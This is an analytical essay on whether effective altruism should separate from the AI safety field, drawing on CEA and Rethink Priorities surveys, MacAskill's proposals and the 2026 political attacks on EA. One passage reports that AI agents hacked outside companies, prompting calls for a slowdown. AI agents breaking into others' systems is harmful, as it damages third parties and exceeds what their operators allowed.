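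Selecting people whom CEA knew probably made researchers look friendlier to EA than they were, which makes the majority for dropping the brand more impressive. It's harder to guess how the choice of leaders affected the results. If the list had included more global health specialists, they might have wanted AI safety to have its own movement, or they might have opposed this for fear of losing influence over donors.

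The two surveys also don't independently confirm each other, because both samples included Open Philanthropy staff and many respondents had read the same arguments. *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024) describes how such surveys could reinforce themselves. If leaders say that existential risk matters most, CEA may invite more people who work on it to the next forum, and their answers will then appear to confirm the first result.

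Several leaders also complained that they didn't know who "we" referred to. For example, someone might want separate student groups at 20 universities but not want CEA to set them up.

### What other community members wanted

CEA let anyone answer many of the same questions through a link in one EA Forum post, and 36 people did. Michel Justen, who wrote up the results, considered them unrepresentative and wished CEA had publicised the survey more.

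These respondents gave an average of 4.1 to the statement that "we" should focus more on building fields than on building EA, compared with the leaders' 4.7. They were close to neutral, while the leaders leaned slightly towards building fields. The gap could be due to chance in samples this small. It could also reflect who reads announcements on the EA Forum.

CEA asked people how they would like EA to evolve as AI safety became more prominent, and seven wanted the two to remain distinct. Four suggested separate infrastructure, such as an AI safety counterpart to CEA. Five were concerned that a close link with EA would put off groups already wary of it and make policy work more difficult. Another five wanted EA to keep giving AI safety resources, mentoring and support. Like the leaders, many of these people wanted EA to support AI safety without the two merging.

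Some objected to giving AI safety special treatment. They saw it as one of several EA causes and argued that people working on different causes learn from one another. Others warned that in animal welfare, tension between EA and non-EA advocates had led to distrust. One proposal was for local EA groups to run AI safety outreach without EA branding, so that the two would share an organisation but have separate content. Another was for EA to become a "community of last resort" for AI safety problems that everyone else neglects.

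### Which forms came about

By late 2026, some forms had advanced much further than others.

| Form | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Name | CEA has kept its name, while many AI safety programmes have names of their own |
| Content of outreach | AI safety groups teach courses on AI, and EA's introductory course also covers AI |
| Local groups | Kairos supports AI safety groups and CEA supports EA groups |
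| Events and offices | EA Global covers every cause, but AI safety also has its own offices and events |
| Funding | Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of what AI safety's main funders give |
| Membership | Nobody has a reliable count |

Leaders still supported separate groups and outreach a year later. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at the forum rated the same statements about AI safety. They again agreed that AI safety needed many more people from outside EA, that top universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups, and that most AI safety outreach should leave out EA ideas.

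Only one answer changed significantly. Agreement that "we" should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas fell by over a point, to slightly below neutral. Leaders may have become less willing to let AI dominate EA. But CEA had chosen the 2024 guests with a focus on branding and funding decisions, so Rethink Priorities cautions that the change may reflect who was invited. The samples were also too small to detect any but large changes. The 2024 guests wanted to give AI 26.8% of EA's money, compared with 47% of resources in 2023, but they were dividing it among a longer list of causes.

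CEA's own policy has been to keep EA broad. In August 2024 Robinson wrote that "EA is not AI safety" and committed CEA to a principles-first approach, which means promoting EA's way of choosing causes instead of a fixed list. One of his reasons was that a friend had spent years trying and failing to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA. He started to take it seriously only after working at Open Philanthropy and talking at length with people who shared his values but ranked causes differently. His experience shows that outreach without EA misses some people, but it can't show how many others would have come to AI safety only through EA.

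In *Stewardship* (2025), CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, Robinson and CEA's chief of staff ruled out breaking up the organisation, renaming it or "becoming an AI org". They kept EA Global and the EA Forum, and planned to improve EA's reputation. CEA, the most prominent EA organisation, therefore did not follow the experts' advice to drop the brand. It had a good reason, since the advice was for organisations that want to contribute to AI safety, and CEA's main purpose is to promote EA.

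Although EA Global kept a broad name, its 2023 conferences gave existential risk more main-stage time than any other cause. About a third of the main-stage content covered subjects common to all causes, such as career skills. Existential risk took up 64% of the rest, or about 43% of the total, compared with about 14% of the total for global health and 10% for animal welfare. Robinson expected AI safety to keep receiving more attention than any other cause, although he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

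One reason was that, when Robinson wrote, most of CEA's funding came from the Open Philanthropy team that worked on catastrophic risks. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. So although CEA was committed to covering every cause, it found it easier to run events on the cause its main funder cared about, and using separate names and groups could not remove that funding constraint.

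CEA tried the cause-specific conference that the eight senior people had favoured, making global catastrophic risks the theme of its 2024 EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area. The reasons Robinson gives include the funder's priorities, curiosity about the format, and the kind of people who usually attended Bay Area events. CEA dropped the theme the next year. The 2025 event was the largest EA Global in the United States since 2022, which suggests that a general conference could still attract many people in the city where AI safety is strongest. The turnout is weak evidence about the effect of the theme, since CEA was also recovering from the FTX scandal.

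An event can drop EA's name and still draw heavily on the same circle, because the people sending the invitations know the same people as before. The Summit on Existential Security, which CEA runs for leaders in work on existential risk, may be an example. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports the views of 59 people who attended that year. One commenter objected that the organisers had mostly invited people with "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views, who represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. A reply defending the survey accepted that description of the guests as fair for an event on existential risk, but said that they still disagreed widely. Another critic named groups with different outlooks, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

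The communities' funding became more closely connected in one respect in July 2025, when CEA merged with EA Funds and the Long-Term Future Fund came under CEA again. According to *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA expects to relaunch the fund with a new scope and name. Applicants may then see less of EA in the fund's name, even though an EA organisation runs it. None of the eight statements about EA and AI safety in the 2023 community survey concerned separate funders, although several respondents complained elsewhere in their answers about relying on Open Philanthropy.

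Evidence about membership is mostly anecdotal. One candidate told CEA that she had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her résumé. An April Fools' post mocking people who call themselves merely "adjacent" to EA embarrassed her, and she applied for a job at CEA. Her story shows that some people hide a connection with EA to protect their careers, and that they can change their minds. However, CEA has an interest in telling it, and people who left EA for good would have had less reason to contact CEA.

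MacAskill has proposed a division of labour that resembles the "community of last resort". In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, based on a memo for the 2025 Meta Coordination Forum, he says he wants EA to help the world through the transition to AGI by working on questions beyond traditional AI safety, such as the welfare of AI systems and the danger that AI will concentrate power in a few hands. He rejects both the view that EA is a "legacy movement" and the view that it should return mainly to its classic causes. EA would keep its name and community but spend more of its time on AI. A global health specialist who had hoped that a separate AI safety movement would leave more room for malaria might find EA even more occupied with AI.

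## The benefits and costs of separating

People give three main reasons for separating EA from AI safety and four for keeping them together. Most of these arguments apply only to some forms of separation. For example, someone who wants EA Global to stay open to every cause can still favour an AI course that leaves out EA.

### Recruiting people who do not share EA's ethics

People can worry about AI without accepting EA's ethics, since concern for their own families is reason enough. Supporters of separation add that EA ideas put off some potential recruits, and that the field would gain more from these people than it would lose by leaving the ideas out.

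*Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (Koehler, 2025) argues that people working on AI do need explicit ethics. Koehler runs the 80,000 Hours website but was giving a personal view. Common sense offers little guidance on whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to AGI, so people who have to settle such questions need practice in working out what is right. One reader of Koehler's draft thought that people could manage without EA for only a short time. In this reader's view, people until recently had to be unusual to take AI seriously before everyone else did, and soon they will have to help choose what kind of future AI creates.

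This is a good reason for some people in the field to study ethics. But an engineer who protects a company's models from theft can do the job well without studying ethics, and people can study it outside EA.

The evidence that EA ideas put people off is fairly thin. AI safety programmes at MIT drew about five times as many applicants as EA programmes, but AI is fashionable, so the gap might have appeared even if every student liked EA. Developers' attitudes matter too, because safety techniques are useful only if developers adopt them. One EA Forum user guessed that adoption would be easier if AI safety didn't look like a weird idea from a small movement. Another warned that specialists who cut themselves off from ordinary machine learning would end up like computer security experts, who patch the worst holes in products that other people have already built. Leaving EA would not by itself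 bring safety researchers closer to developers.

Recruiters may now say too little about EA. In 2022 Claire Zabel, who had helped run Open Philanthropy's survey two years earlier, advised people recruiting for work on existential risk to talk more about transformative technology and less about EA and longtermism. MacAskill argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the shift away from EA had since gone too far, and Zabel agreed in the comments. She expects EAs to be among the people most likely to study neglected questions about AI rigorously.

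### Shared errors and scandals

When communities share donors, staff and ideas, problems in one tend to affect the others. When FTX collapsed, AI safety projects lost a funder because of a fraud that had nothing to do with AI. Supporters of separation conclude that AI safety should not depend on the fortunes of effective altruism.

Having separate donors could make AI safety groups less likely to all lose their funding at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups of equal size rely on one donor, who has a 10% chance of collapsing in any given year. If each group instead had its own donor with the same chance of collapsing, and the collapses were independent, the chance of all ten groups losing their funding in the same year would fall from one in ten to one in ten billion. The field would lose the same amount of money on average, but small losses would be more frequent, since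 at least one group would lose its donor in about two years out of three.

Several donors' fortunes depend on the same few AI companies, so those fortunes could shrink at the same time even if none of the donors had any link to EA. Changing a group's name might protect its reputation, but it would not reduce this risk.

Friendships can also make people slow to criticise one another. David Manheim, commenting on Koehler's post, worries that EA works as a worldwide community whose members trust each other too much. Manheim thinks belonging to a single community has weakened people's ability to oppose AI companies, and credits the point to Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development.

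Separating from EA would do little about this, since many of the friendships are between people who all work on AI. It could even make the problem worse by reducing contact with EAs who work on malaria or animal welfare. They are well placed to be sceptical, because they often know the arguments for AI safety well and have no career at stake in them. A separate AI safety community would not be free of scandal either. Koehler notes that the rationalist community has also had a few members who went on to do harm.

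### Crowding out other causes

AI safety may take up so much of EA that other causes suffer. Separation would help those causes if AI safety is taking conference places, advice and attention from them, and if they would get these back once AI safety left.

The complaint is fair about career advice, since 80,000 Hours has openly moved its writers and researchers from other causes to AI. The evidence about conferences is more anecdotal. One EA Forum user who had talked to global health specialists at EA events sensed that some weren't sure they still belonged there.

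Rethink Priorities has asked people in EA several times how satisfied they are with the community, on a scale from 1 to 10. *Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a survey of 398 people from the winter of 2023–24. The table compares its results with earlier and later ones.

| When people answered | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 2020, full EA Survey | 7.26 |
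| 2022, full EA Survey | 7.16 |
| Late 2022, after FTX collapsed | 6.99 |
| Winter 2023–24, smaller survey | 6.77 |
| 2024, full EA Survey | 7.11 |

The recovery in 2024 may be smaller than it looks. People who reached the winter survey through the EA Forum were less satisfied than those who came through an email to earlier respondents.

Moss and colleagues also invited people to explain any dissatisfaction, and 304 did. Of these, 16% said that too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason. Slightly more gave each of four other reasons: the way EA chooses causes (22%), leadership (20%), diversity and inclusion (19%) and scandals (18%). The figures overlap, because many people who complained about the choice of causes meant that EA favoured AI. Another 38 people had different complaints about causes, and only four of them mentioned global poverty.

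In the 2024 survey, people who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied. For global health, satisfaction was highest among people who gave it a middling priority and lower among those who gave it the highest. Engagement may explain part of this pattern, because highly engaged people lean towards AI and were also more satisfied in *EA Survey 2022*, with an average rating of 7.40 compared with 6.84 for less engaged people.

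However, supporters of global health do not seem to be planning to leave. In 2024, 86% of all respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and the answers hardly varied with the priority people gave to AI or global health. These results don't include people who had already left. The winter survey provides weak evidence about that group, since 39% of respondents had become less engaged over the previous year and only 29% more engaged. But that year also followed the FTX scandal, so the decline can't be attributed to AI alone.

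It is less clear that other causes would gain from a separation. In a hypothetical conference with 1,000 places, 100 go to people in global health. AI safety then leaves, and its funder stops paying for 600 places. If global health keeps its 100, its share rises from 10% to 25%, but no more of its people can attend. EA's other causes would gain attention, but they would gain places only if another funder paid for them. CEA would have to look for one, because most of its funding in 2024 came from a team that works on catastrophic risks.

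### Whether EA improves safety work

Defenders of a close relationship say that EA involvement makes people better at AI safety because it teaches them to consider how large a problem is and how few people are working on it. This is an argument against separation only if these habits are useful, people get them from EA, and a separate field would lack them.

In a 2023 survey, CEA asked AI safety experts whether, among equally talented people, engaging with EA generally makes AI safety work better or worse. "Engaging" meant things like going to EA Global or being active in a student group, and "better" meant more likely to reduce catastrophic risks. Justen and colleagues report that 14 experts answered, and their average rating was 4.9 on a 7-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

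About five of them said that sustained contact with EA helped most people reason well, take risks seriously and choose sensible priorities. Some also said that EA could give people bad associations, such as a reputation for being cultish, and could direct promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work.

A score of 4.9 is less than one point above the midpoint, so even these experts thought the benefit was modest. CEA had also chosen experts its staff knew, and 40 of the 54 it contacted didn't answer this question. If those 40 would have averaged below about 3.7, the average for all 54 would have been below the midpoint. The result is reasonable evidence that people close to EA find it helpful, but weak evidence about the rest of the field.

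Others make stronger claims from experience. Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 influence survey and funds work in both communities, thinks EAs still outperform other people in AI safety, for example at starting new lines of research. The grant-maker Caleb Parikh thinks almost everyone making a top-tier positive contribution to AI has EA-type values, whether or not they call themselves EAs. Parikh lists thirteen people, including Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but acknowledges knowing a lot of EAs.

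The list is less impressive than it looks. As one critic replied, most people who prevent AI disasters in the way EA recommends will naturally share EA's values. If "top-tier" included research on cultural bias or AI's effects on jobs, EAs would probably make up a very small proportion of it. Another critic objected that the people who build the models have far more influence on AI than anyone on the list. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly broke with EA after board members with EA ties tried to fire him.

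Even if EAs do better work, EA may not have taught them how. One reader of Koehler's draft thought that EA's ideas do most of their good by attracting people who already think that way and connecting them. Koehler disagreed, and thought the material also develops people who are only partly inclined towards EA. If EA mainly attracts a certain kind of person, the AI safety field can leave EA out of its own courses and keep recruiting from EA groups. But students on those courses would miss any useful habits that EA does teach.

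Elmore thinks the effect is harmful. In a reply to Koehler, Elmore called AI safety within EA "a talent program for Anthropic" and said that people trained to think for themselves kept reaching the same conclusion, that they should work with AI companies. Ben West, who has worked on several AI safety projects, replied that the least glamorous of them had been more than 80% EAs, while trust and safety teams at the leading companies usually seemed to be less than 25% EAs.

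They could both be right, since EAs might do most of the unglamorous work and still leave it too often to join Anthropic. The fellowship data suggest that most trained researchers stay in safety, but they don't show whether those at AI companies would do more good elsewhere. Someone who thinks that Anthropic makes the world more dangerous should count part of EA's success at recruitment as a harm.

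### Common assumptions

Colleagues who share assumptions can start work without first arguing about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, or whether a 1% chance of one is worth trying to reduce. Shlegeris has told MacAskill that sharing these assumptions is important for working well with other safety researchers.

Common ground saves time, but people can get it without EA. A seven-week course on AI safety can explain the field's concerns without asking students to compare AI with malaria as a priority. Shared assumptions are also a drawback when they are wrong, for the same reasons that hiring from a small circle is risky.

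Raymond D, a commenter on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, works on gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence little by little as AI takes over their roles. EAs tend to judge actions by their consequences and to think about the welfare of individuals. Raymond thinks this outlook suits some questions about AI better than it suits questions about cultural change, or about power moving from individuals to large systems. Raymond would not press a button that doubled the number of people working on these questions if all the newcomers leaned towards EA's way of thinking. This is a strong objection in a young subject, where a few dozen people with the same habits of thought can decide which questions everyone else asks.

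### Noticing new problems

A field that stops comparing problems may overlook new ones. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes people who think EA has done its job by pointing them to AI, and who now want to build organisations and political alliances. Koehler thinks the search for problems to work on is far from over, and compares the effort to make AI go well to a start-up that is still testing products, not a factory that only needs more workers. For example, researchers have only recently begun to take seriously the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, and are still working out what to do about it.

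In 2023, EA leaders disagreed about how likely it was that EA was neglecting a major cause. They gave an average probability of 26% that some neglected cause deserved more than a fifth of EA's resources, but half of them said 10% or less. Several suggested the minds of AI systems or the governance of a world after AGI as candidates. Some objected that the question they were asked was too vague, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the leaders' opinions.

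The habit of comparing causes is also useful for choosing between projects within AI safety. One commenter on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* complained that many people compare causes once, settle on AI safety and never compare anything again. The commenter thought that even a crude test of scale, neglectedness and tractability would have led them to question how much the field spends on interpretability.

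This is a reason against separation only if EAs are unusually good at noticing new problems. Koehler thinks they are, and finds the other candidates less suitable. Rationalists care more about reasoning well than about doing good. AI safety professionals prefer concrete action to big moral questions. The School for Moral Ambition, a newer movement that encourages socially useful careers, doesn't focus on AI. Koehler would consider a new movement devoted to AI but thinks it would take too long to build and would probably fail.

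EA has a mixed record of noticing new problems. It took up AI early, but MacAskill says that very few people in EA now look for new causes. Another commenter pointed out that AI ethics researchers and others with no ties to EA were already studying some of the questions that EAs have recently taken up, such as AI's effects on democracy. If EAs left, AI safety would therefore lose some of its ability to notice new problems, but it could recover part of that ability by reading more widely.

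### What EA would lose

Separation could leave EA with fewer people, less money and less intellectual life. MacAskill thinks the intellectual decline has already begun. He finds the EA Forum "pretty underwhelming" and considers LessWrong a much better place to get a serious response to an essay. Many experienced EAs still discuss how to do good, but in person or in private documents, so newcomers learn little from them. He thinks the decline could reinforce itself, because a dull forum attracts few good writers.

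Zabel replied that most of these people still held EA's values and wanted to do as much good as possible, but no longer thought that building EA was the best way to do it. This is encouraging for AI safety and for the world, but it doesn't help students in cities where nobody experienced comes to meetings.

Some commenters thought MacAskill was too gloomy. Nick Laing argued that EA should be judged by what it does as well as by its ideas, and mentioned charities EA had helped to start, progress against factory farming, and the $310 million GiveWell had raised in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. An academic said that much of the best writing connected with EA now appears in magazines and journals, where editors check it more carefully and more people outside EA read it.

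A reader who had seen both kinds of student group at university made the more basic objection that EA was worth preserving only if it was one of the best ways to do good. The reader suspected that some EAs were starting from the wish to save EA and looking for reasons afterwards. That warning is fair, but a donor who cares about malaria has a good reason to mind if EA declines, because EA groups still persuade people to give to malaria charities.

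### MacAskill's third way

In an October 2025 post, MacAskill proposes in detail how to keep EA and work on AI together. He rejects two futures for EA. In one, EA is a "legacy movement" that fades away after giving people a head start on AI. He often encounters this view at Constellation and among others deeply involved in AI safety. In the other, EA returns to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. MacAskill supports CEA's principles-first approach but fears that people use it as cover for promoting the same causes as before.

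His third way is for EA to make the transition to a world after AGI a major part of its mission, while continuing its work on global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks and its own community. He adds eleven areas as examples, which this table groups by subject.

| Subject | Areas MacAskill adds |
|---|---|
| AI systems themselves | AI character (how the systems should behave), AI welfare, economic and political rights for AIs |
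| Power | Coups that use AI, preserving democracy, gradual disempowerment |
| Knowledge and decisions | AI-driven persuasion, AI tools for better reasoning and coordination |
| The long run | Governing space, s-risks (suffering on an enormous scale), macrostrategy (working out which large questions matter most) |

He also gives rough shares of attention.

| Part of EA | Share MacAskill suggests |
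|---|---|
| Course content on causes other than AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health | 30% or more |
| Online debate about the transition to a world after AGI | About 50% |
| People working mainly on causes outside the classic ones | 15% now, rising to 30% or more |
| People who think they might move into such work within a few years | 50% or more |

Following these numbers would leave less room for older causes. Suppose a course now splits its time equally among AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health. If organisers cut all four equally so that new material fills 30% of the course, global health's share falls from 25% to 17.5%. MacAskill replies that AI affects almost every cause, so someone who works on poverty should also ask how poor countries could benefit from it. He wants people to choose for themselves and expects many to disagree with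 him.

MacAskill's main reason for the change is that the new areas are important and almost nobody works on them. AI safety has MATS and many other fellowships, and a new researcher at some companies could earn about $1 million a year including shares. Someone who campaigns in public on AI earns much less and gets far more abuse. MacAskill also thinks the new areas suit EAs, who are used to strange ideas and to changing their minds, and that the unanswered questions would make EA interesting again.

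Student groups have another reason to take up these subjects. The typical member is about 20 and needs perhaps three years to become useful in AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028. If powerful AI arrives before then, that person will be too late to help make it safe but may still be able to help society adapt.

MacAskill also thinks EA should now give more weight to improving its culture than to growing. He uses a simple formula from economics:

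V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

V is the good that EA does, K is its money, L is its labour, and A is its culture, institutions and knowledge. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much money matters compared with labour. If K and L both double, V doubles too, so a 10% improvement in A then adds twice as much good as it would have before. MacAskill expects billions of dollars in new donations, so he thinks knowing how to use money well is becoming more valuable than raising more of it. He adds that he is not an economist and that a better model would include diminishing returns.

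He accepts that the new areas lack organisations and fellowships. Most people would therefore follow other careers for now and move into these areas later, much as EAs interested in AI did around 2014. Until then, he wants experienced EAs to write on the Forum, go to more conferences and speak openly about their connection to EA. AI safety groups would also cover more of the new areas.

### Objections to the third way

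Some people think that AI will either take over or be so powerful that nothing else on MacAskill's list matters. Toby Ord used simple figures to show why even a pessimist might spread effort across problems. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value. That leaves a 1% chance of a very good future. Removing either danger would raise it to 10%, but halving both would raise it to about 30% (0.55 × 0.55).

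MacAskill replied with less favourable numbers. If the chance of a takeover is 90% but other problems would destroy only half the future's value, eliminating the takeover risk does slightly more good than halving both problems. He still preferred a mixture, because halving two problems is probably easier than solving one completely.

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, doubted that people could solve the new problems in time. Protecting the welfare of AI systems, for example, may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have sought for centuries. Dai thought that solving one or more of these problems might require pausing AI development for decades, and that people who built careers on quicker solutions would become overconfident in them and so find it harder to support a pause.

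MacAskill answered that he also favoured slowing down, but that short delays probably bring most of the benefit. If each doubling of the time available is worth the same, going from six months to a year helps as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. Dai replied that this may not hold when people must solve several problems at once. In Dai's example, the chance of solving one problem with a pause of *x* years might be 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10), and the chance of solving all four of a set of independent problems is that number to the fourth power.

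| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

For a single problem, the second decade adds only half as much as the first, but for all four it adds slightly more. The numbers are invented, but they show that the value of a long pause depends on whether people need to solve every problem or would benefit from solving some of them. Partial success seems worthwhile in most of MacAskill's areas, such as preventing coups, which supports his view. Dai's warning about careers is convincing either way, because people rarely campaign to delay the work they are paid to do.

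Michael Dickens concluded in 2026 that if MacAskill favours a pause when AI reaches human level, preparing for one should rank at least as high as the areas on MacAskill's list. Governments would have to agree on limits and find ways to track computer chips, and few people are working on either. MacAskill's list doesn't include preparing for a pause as an area of its own, and he would have a better answer to Dai if it did.

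Laing was more concerned about people who already have careers. Someone who has spent ten years learning to run health programmes may do less good as a beginner in AI rights. The reader who had compared student groups worried similarly about newcomers. The new areas have few mentors and little feedback, so a beginner could easily do nothing useful or push a young subject in a bad direction. MacAskill's suggestion that most people wait before moving partly answers this objection. It also means EAs would talk about the new areas much more than they worked on them for some years.

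Dai also disliked having EA as the main home for this work, because people might think they had to be unusually altruistic to join in. MacAskill agreed that many groups should be involved, but said that almost nobody else was doing the work. He compared the situation to the early years of AI alignment, when nearly all the researchers were EAs or rationalists. The comparison also weakens his case, because people have spent years trying to loosen the ties that AI safety formed with those communities in that period.

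### Who bears the costs

The costs of either choice fall on different people.

| Who bears the cost | If the communities stay close | If they separate |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety field | Some recruits stay away, and EA's crises spread to the field | Fewer people question the field's priorities |
| EA's other causes | AI takes conference places, advice and status | Donors, speakers and experienced members leave |
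| Newcomers | They may feel pressure to put AI first | They have to choose a community before they know what they want to work on |
| The public | People with similar views make decisions that affect everyone | The field may neglect dangers that no employer pays anyone to study |

Newcomers and the public have little say in whether the two communities separate. A leader who dislikes the new arrangement can move to another organisation and keep the same friends. A student interested in malaria who finds only an AI safety group may never learn that EA exists. But a student who joins a mixed group may spend two years on AI because everyone impressive there works on it. Organisers can easily miss both problems because they rarely hear from people who never came or who later regretted their choice.

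The public has the most at stake, since everyone is exposed to the risks from AI and deaths from malaria matter far more than the quality of a conference. The arguments about recruits, errors and new problems should be judged by whether separation makes a catastrophe less likely. A small reduction in that probability could outweigh considerable inconvenience to EA. But nobody has measured such a reduction, so people should not treat it as certain when they compare it with health programmes that already save lives.

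### Which arguments count against which form

Few of the arguments support or oppose all six forms of separation.

| Argument | What it supports or opposes | What it hardly affects |
|---|---|---|
| People can worry about AI without EA's ethics | Supports separate outreach and student groups | Funding |
| Errors and scandals spread | Supports more independent funding | Course content |
| AI crowds out other causes | Supports some separate events and advice | The names of AI safety groups |
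| EA improves safety work | Opposes leaving EA out of everything, or discouraging EAs from joining the field | Names and funding |
| Common assumptions help colleagues | Opposes separate offices and events | Names |
| Someone has to notice new problems | Opposes ending contact between the communities | Names and separate student groups |
| EA would lose people, money and ideas | Opposes a loss of members, donors and shared events | Content of AI safety courses |

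The arguments for staying close are weak objections to a separate name. In the winter survey of 2023–24, 31% of respondents had already stopped referring to EA while still promoting its ideas or projects. However, Moss pointed out in the comments on *Updates on community health survey results* that promoting each project under its own name gives up the advantages of a single, established brand. For example, someone who likes an AI course may never hear of the charities that EA recommends. Organisers could make this less likely by telling students about EA at the end of the course.

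Separate student groups are harder to judge. They make it easier to recruit people who dislike EA, but they can also leave the EA group without organisers. Shared events on questions such as AI welfare would keep members of the two groups in touch, and would take little effort on a campus with enough people to run both.

The arguments conflict most over money. AI safety would be more secure with donors who have no connection to EA, but EA could lose much of its income if its current donors left with AI safety. New donors to AI safety would avoid this conflict, because the field would depend less on Coefficient Giving, and Coefficient could keep funding EA's conferences and groups.

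## Public association, political attack and disavowal

Finding new donors takes years, and critics of AI safety are already attacking. In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking EA by name, after prominent people had called for slower AI development. The dispute over AI policy caused problems for EA, including its members who work on malaria, just as the FTX scandal had shown that problems in EA could damage AI safety.

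### The attacks of autumn 2026

After AI agents hacked outside companies several times, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. President Trump rejected these calls. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax".

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes how officials attacked EA that week. A Pentagon account on X posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said that organisations linked to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes a second post that showed Trump, fist raised,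 over a picture of the Pentagon and said that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) treats such posts as part of an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The following week a memo about EA, written by a political adviser to Trump, circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy, which they described in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser accused EA of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo's author also named Amodei among the people who built EA's network, and described his family's and company's connections as "the Anthropic knot". The adviser doesn't work for the White House, so the memo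 is not a statement of government policy, although some later reports called it a White House memo. Officials had, however, already attacked EA in public.

EA was a convenient target because about 70% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey leaned left, and some EAs study subjects that are easy to mock, such as the minds of shrimp. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, argues that opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit wider public worry about AI before it leads to new laws. This is plausible, because the administration objected to a slowdown, and Trump's "hoax" remark didn't depend on EA. But hostility to EA extends beyond Trump's allies. A Democratic donor invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that EAs' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

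Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, answered mildly. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," he told AFP in the report carried by eNCA, adding that EA could explain itself better. He saw the attention as a reason to open up, since people were now curious, and cited attendance at October's EA Global in New York as a sign that the movement was recovering. Better explanations might help with a reader who thinks EAs value shrimp over children, but they are unlikely to persuade an official who understands that many EAs want stricter rules for AI and who opposes those rules.

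Peter Singer replied more combatively in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He wrote that donors had directed $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and that most people familiar with EA's principles support it. The donations are a good answer to the charge that EA neglects living people. The claim about support is weaker, because people who know a movement's principles often already like it.

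### What the Politico poll can and cannot show

Forlini also cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the administration's campaign began. The poll can't show that the attacks failed or backfired.

A single poll result can't show whether concern has changed. Even if an earlier poll had asked the same question and found less concern, the attacks weren't the only news that could explain the increase. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the heads of the largest AI companies had asked for a slowdown. If that other news alone would have raised the figure to 66%, the attacks would have lowered it by three percentage points, even though the resulting 63% might still be a record.

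The question also wasn't about EA. Someone could decide that EA is a cult and still fear AI as much as before. To measure the campaign's effect, pollsters could show the Pentagon's posts to a random half of their sample, then ask everyone about AI, regulation and EA. A difference between the halves would be good evidence of the posts' effect, at least in the short term.

### Association, influence and direction

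The attacks depend on links between EA and people who work on AI. Those links are of different kinds, and they need different evidence.

| Relation to EA | Meaning | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Someone shares a friend, funder, event or past employer with EA | Grant lists, CVs, conference programmes |
| Influence | EA ideas changed what someone believes or does | The person's own account, or a change of plans after meeting the ideas |
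| Direction | An EA leader or organisation can decide what someone does | Instructions, conditions on a grant, control of a board |

A person can be associated with EA without being influenced by it, like a Coefficient Giving grantee who rejects EA, or influenced by it without meeting anyone involved, like a student who changes career after reading a library book on EA. A funder can direct a grantee's work if the grantee has no other source of funding, but a grant alone doesn't show that this has happened.

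In public argument, people often show that an organization has ties to effective altruism and then write as if they had shown that effective altruists direct it. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and cites as support that Amodei was among the first EAs. That evidence concerns Amodei's past and can't show who makes decisions at a company whose large investors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same habit appears in the White House memo, whose author has little else in common with Torres, a philosopher, so it is not limited to one political side.

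Torres and Timnit Gebru also coined the term "TESCREAL" in 2023 for seven sets of ideas that include transhumanism, rationalism, EA and longtermism. Historians may find the term useful because the same people often took up several of these ideas. But it also groups people who give to malaria charities with people who hope to merge with machines.

Some versions of the argument leave a person no way to rebut it. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes newly rich Anthropic staff as open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight" or people who are at least "EA-curious". The second description fits both an employee who denies being an effective altruist and one who says nothing.

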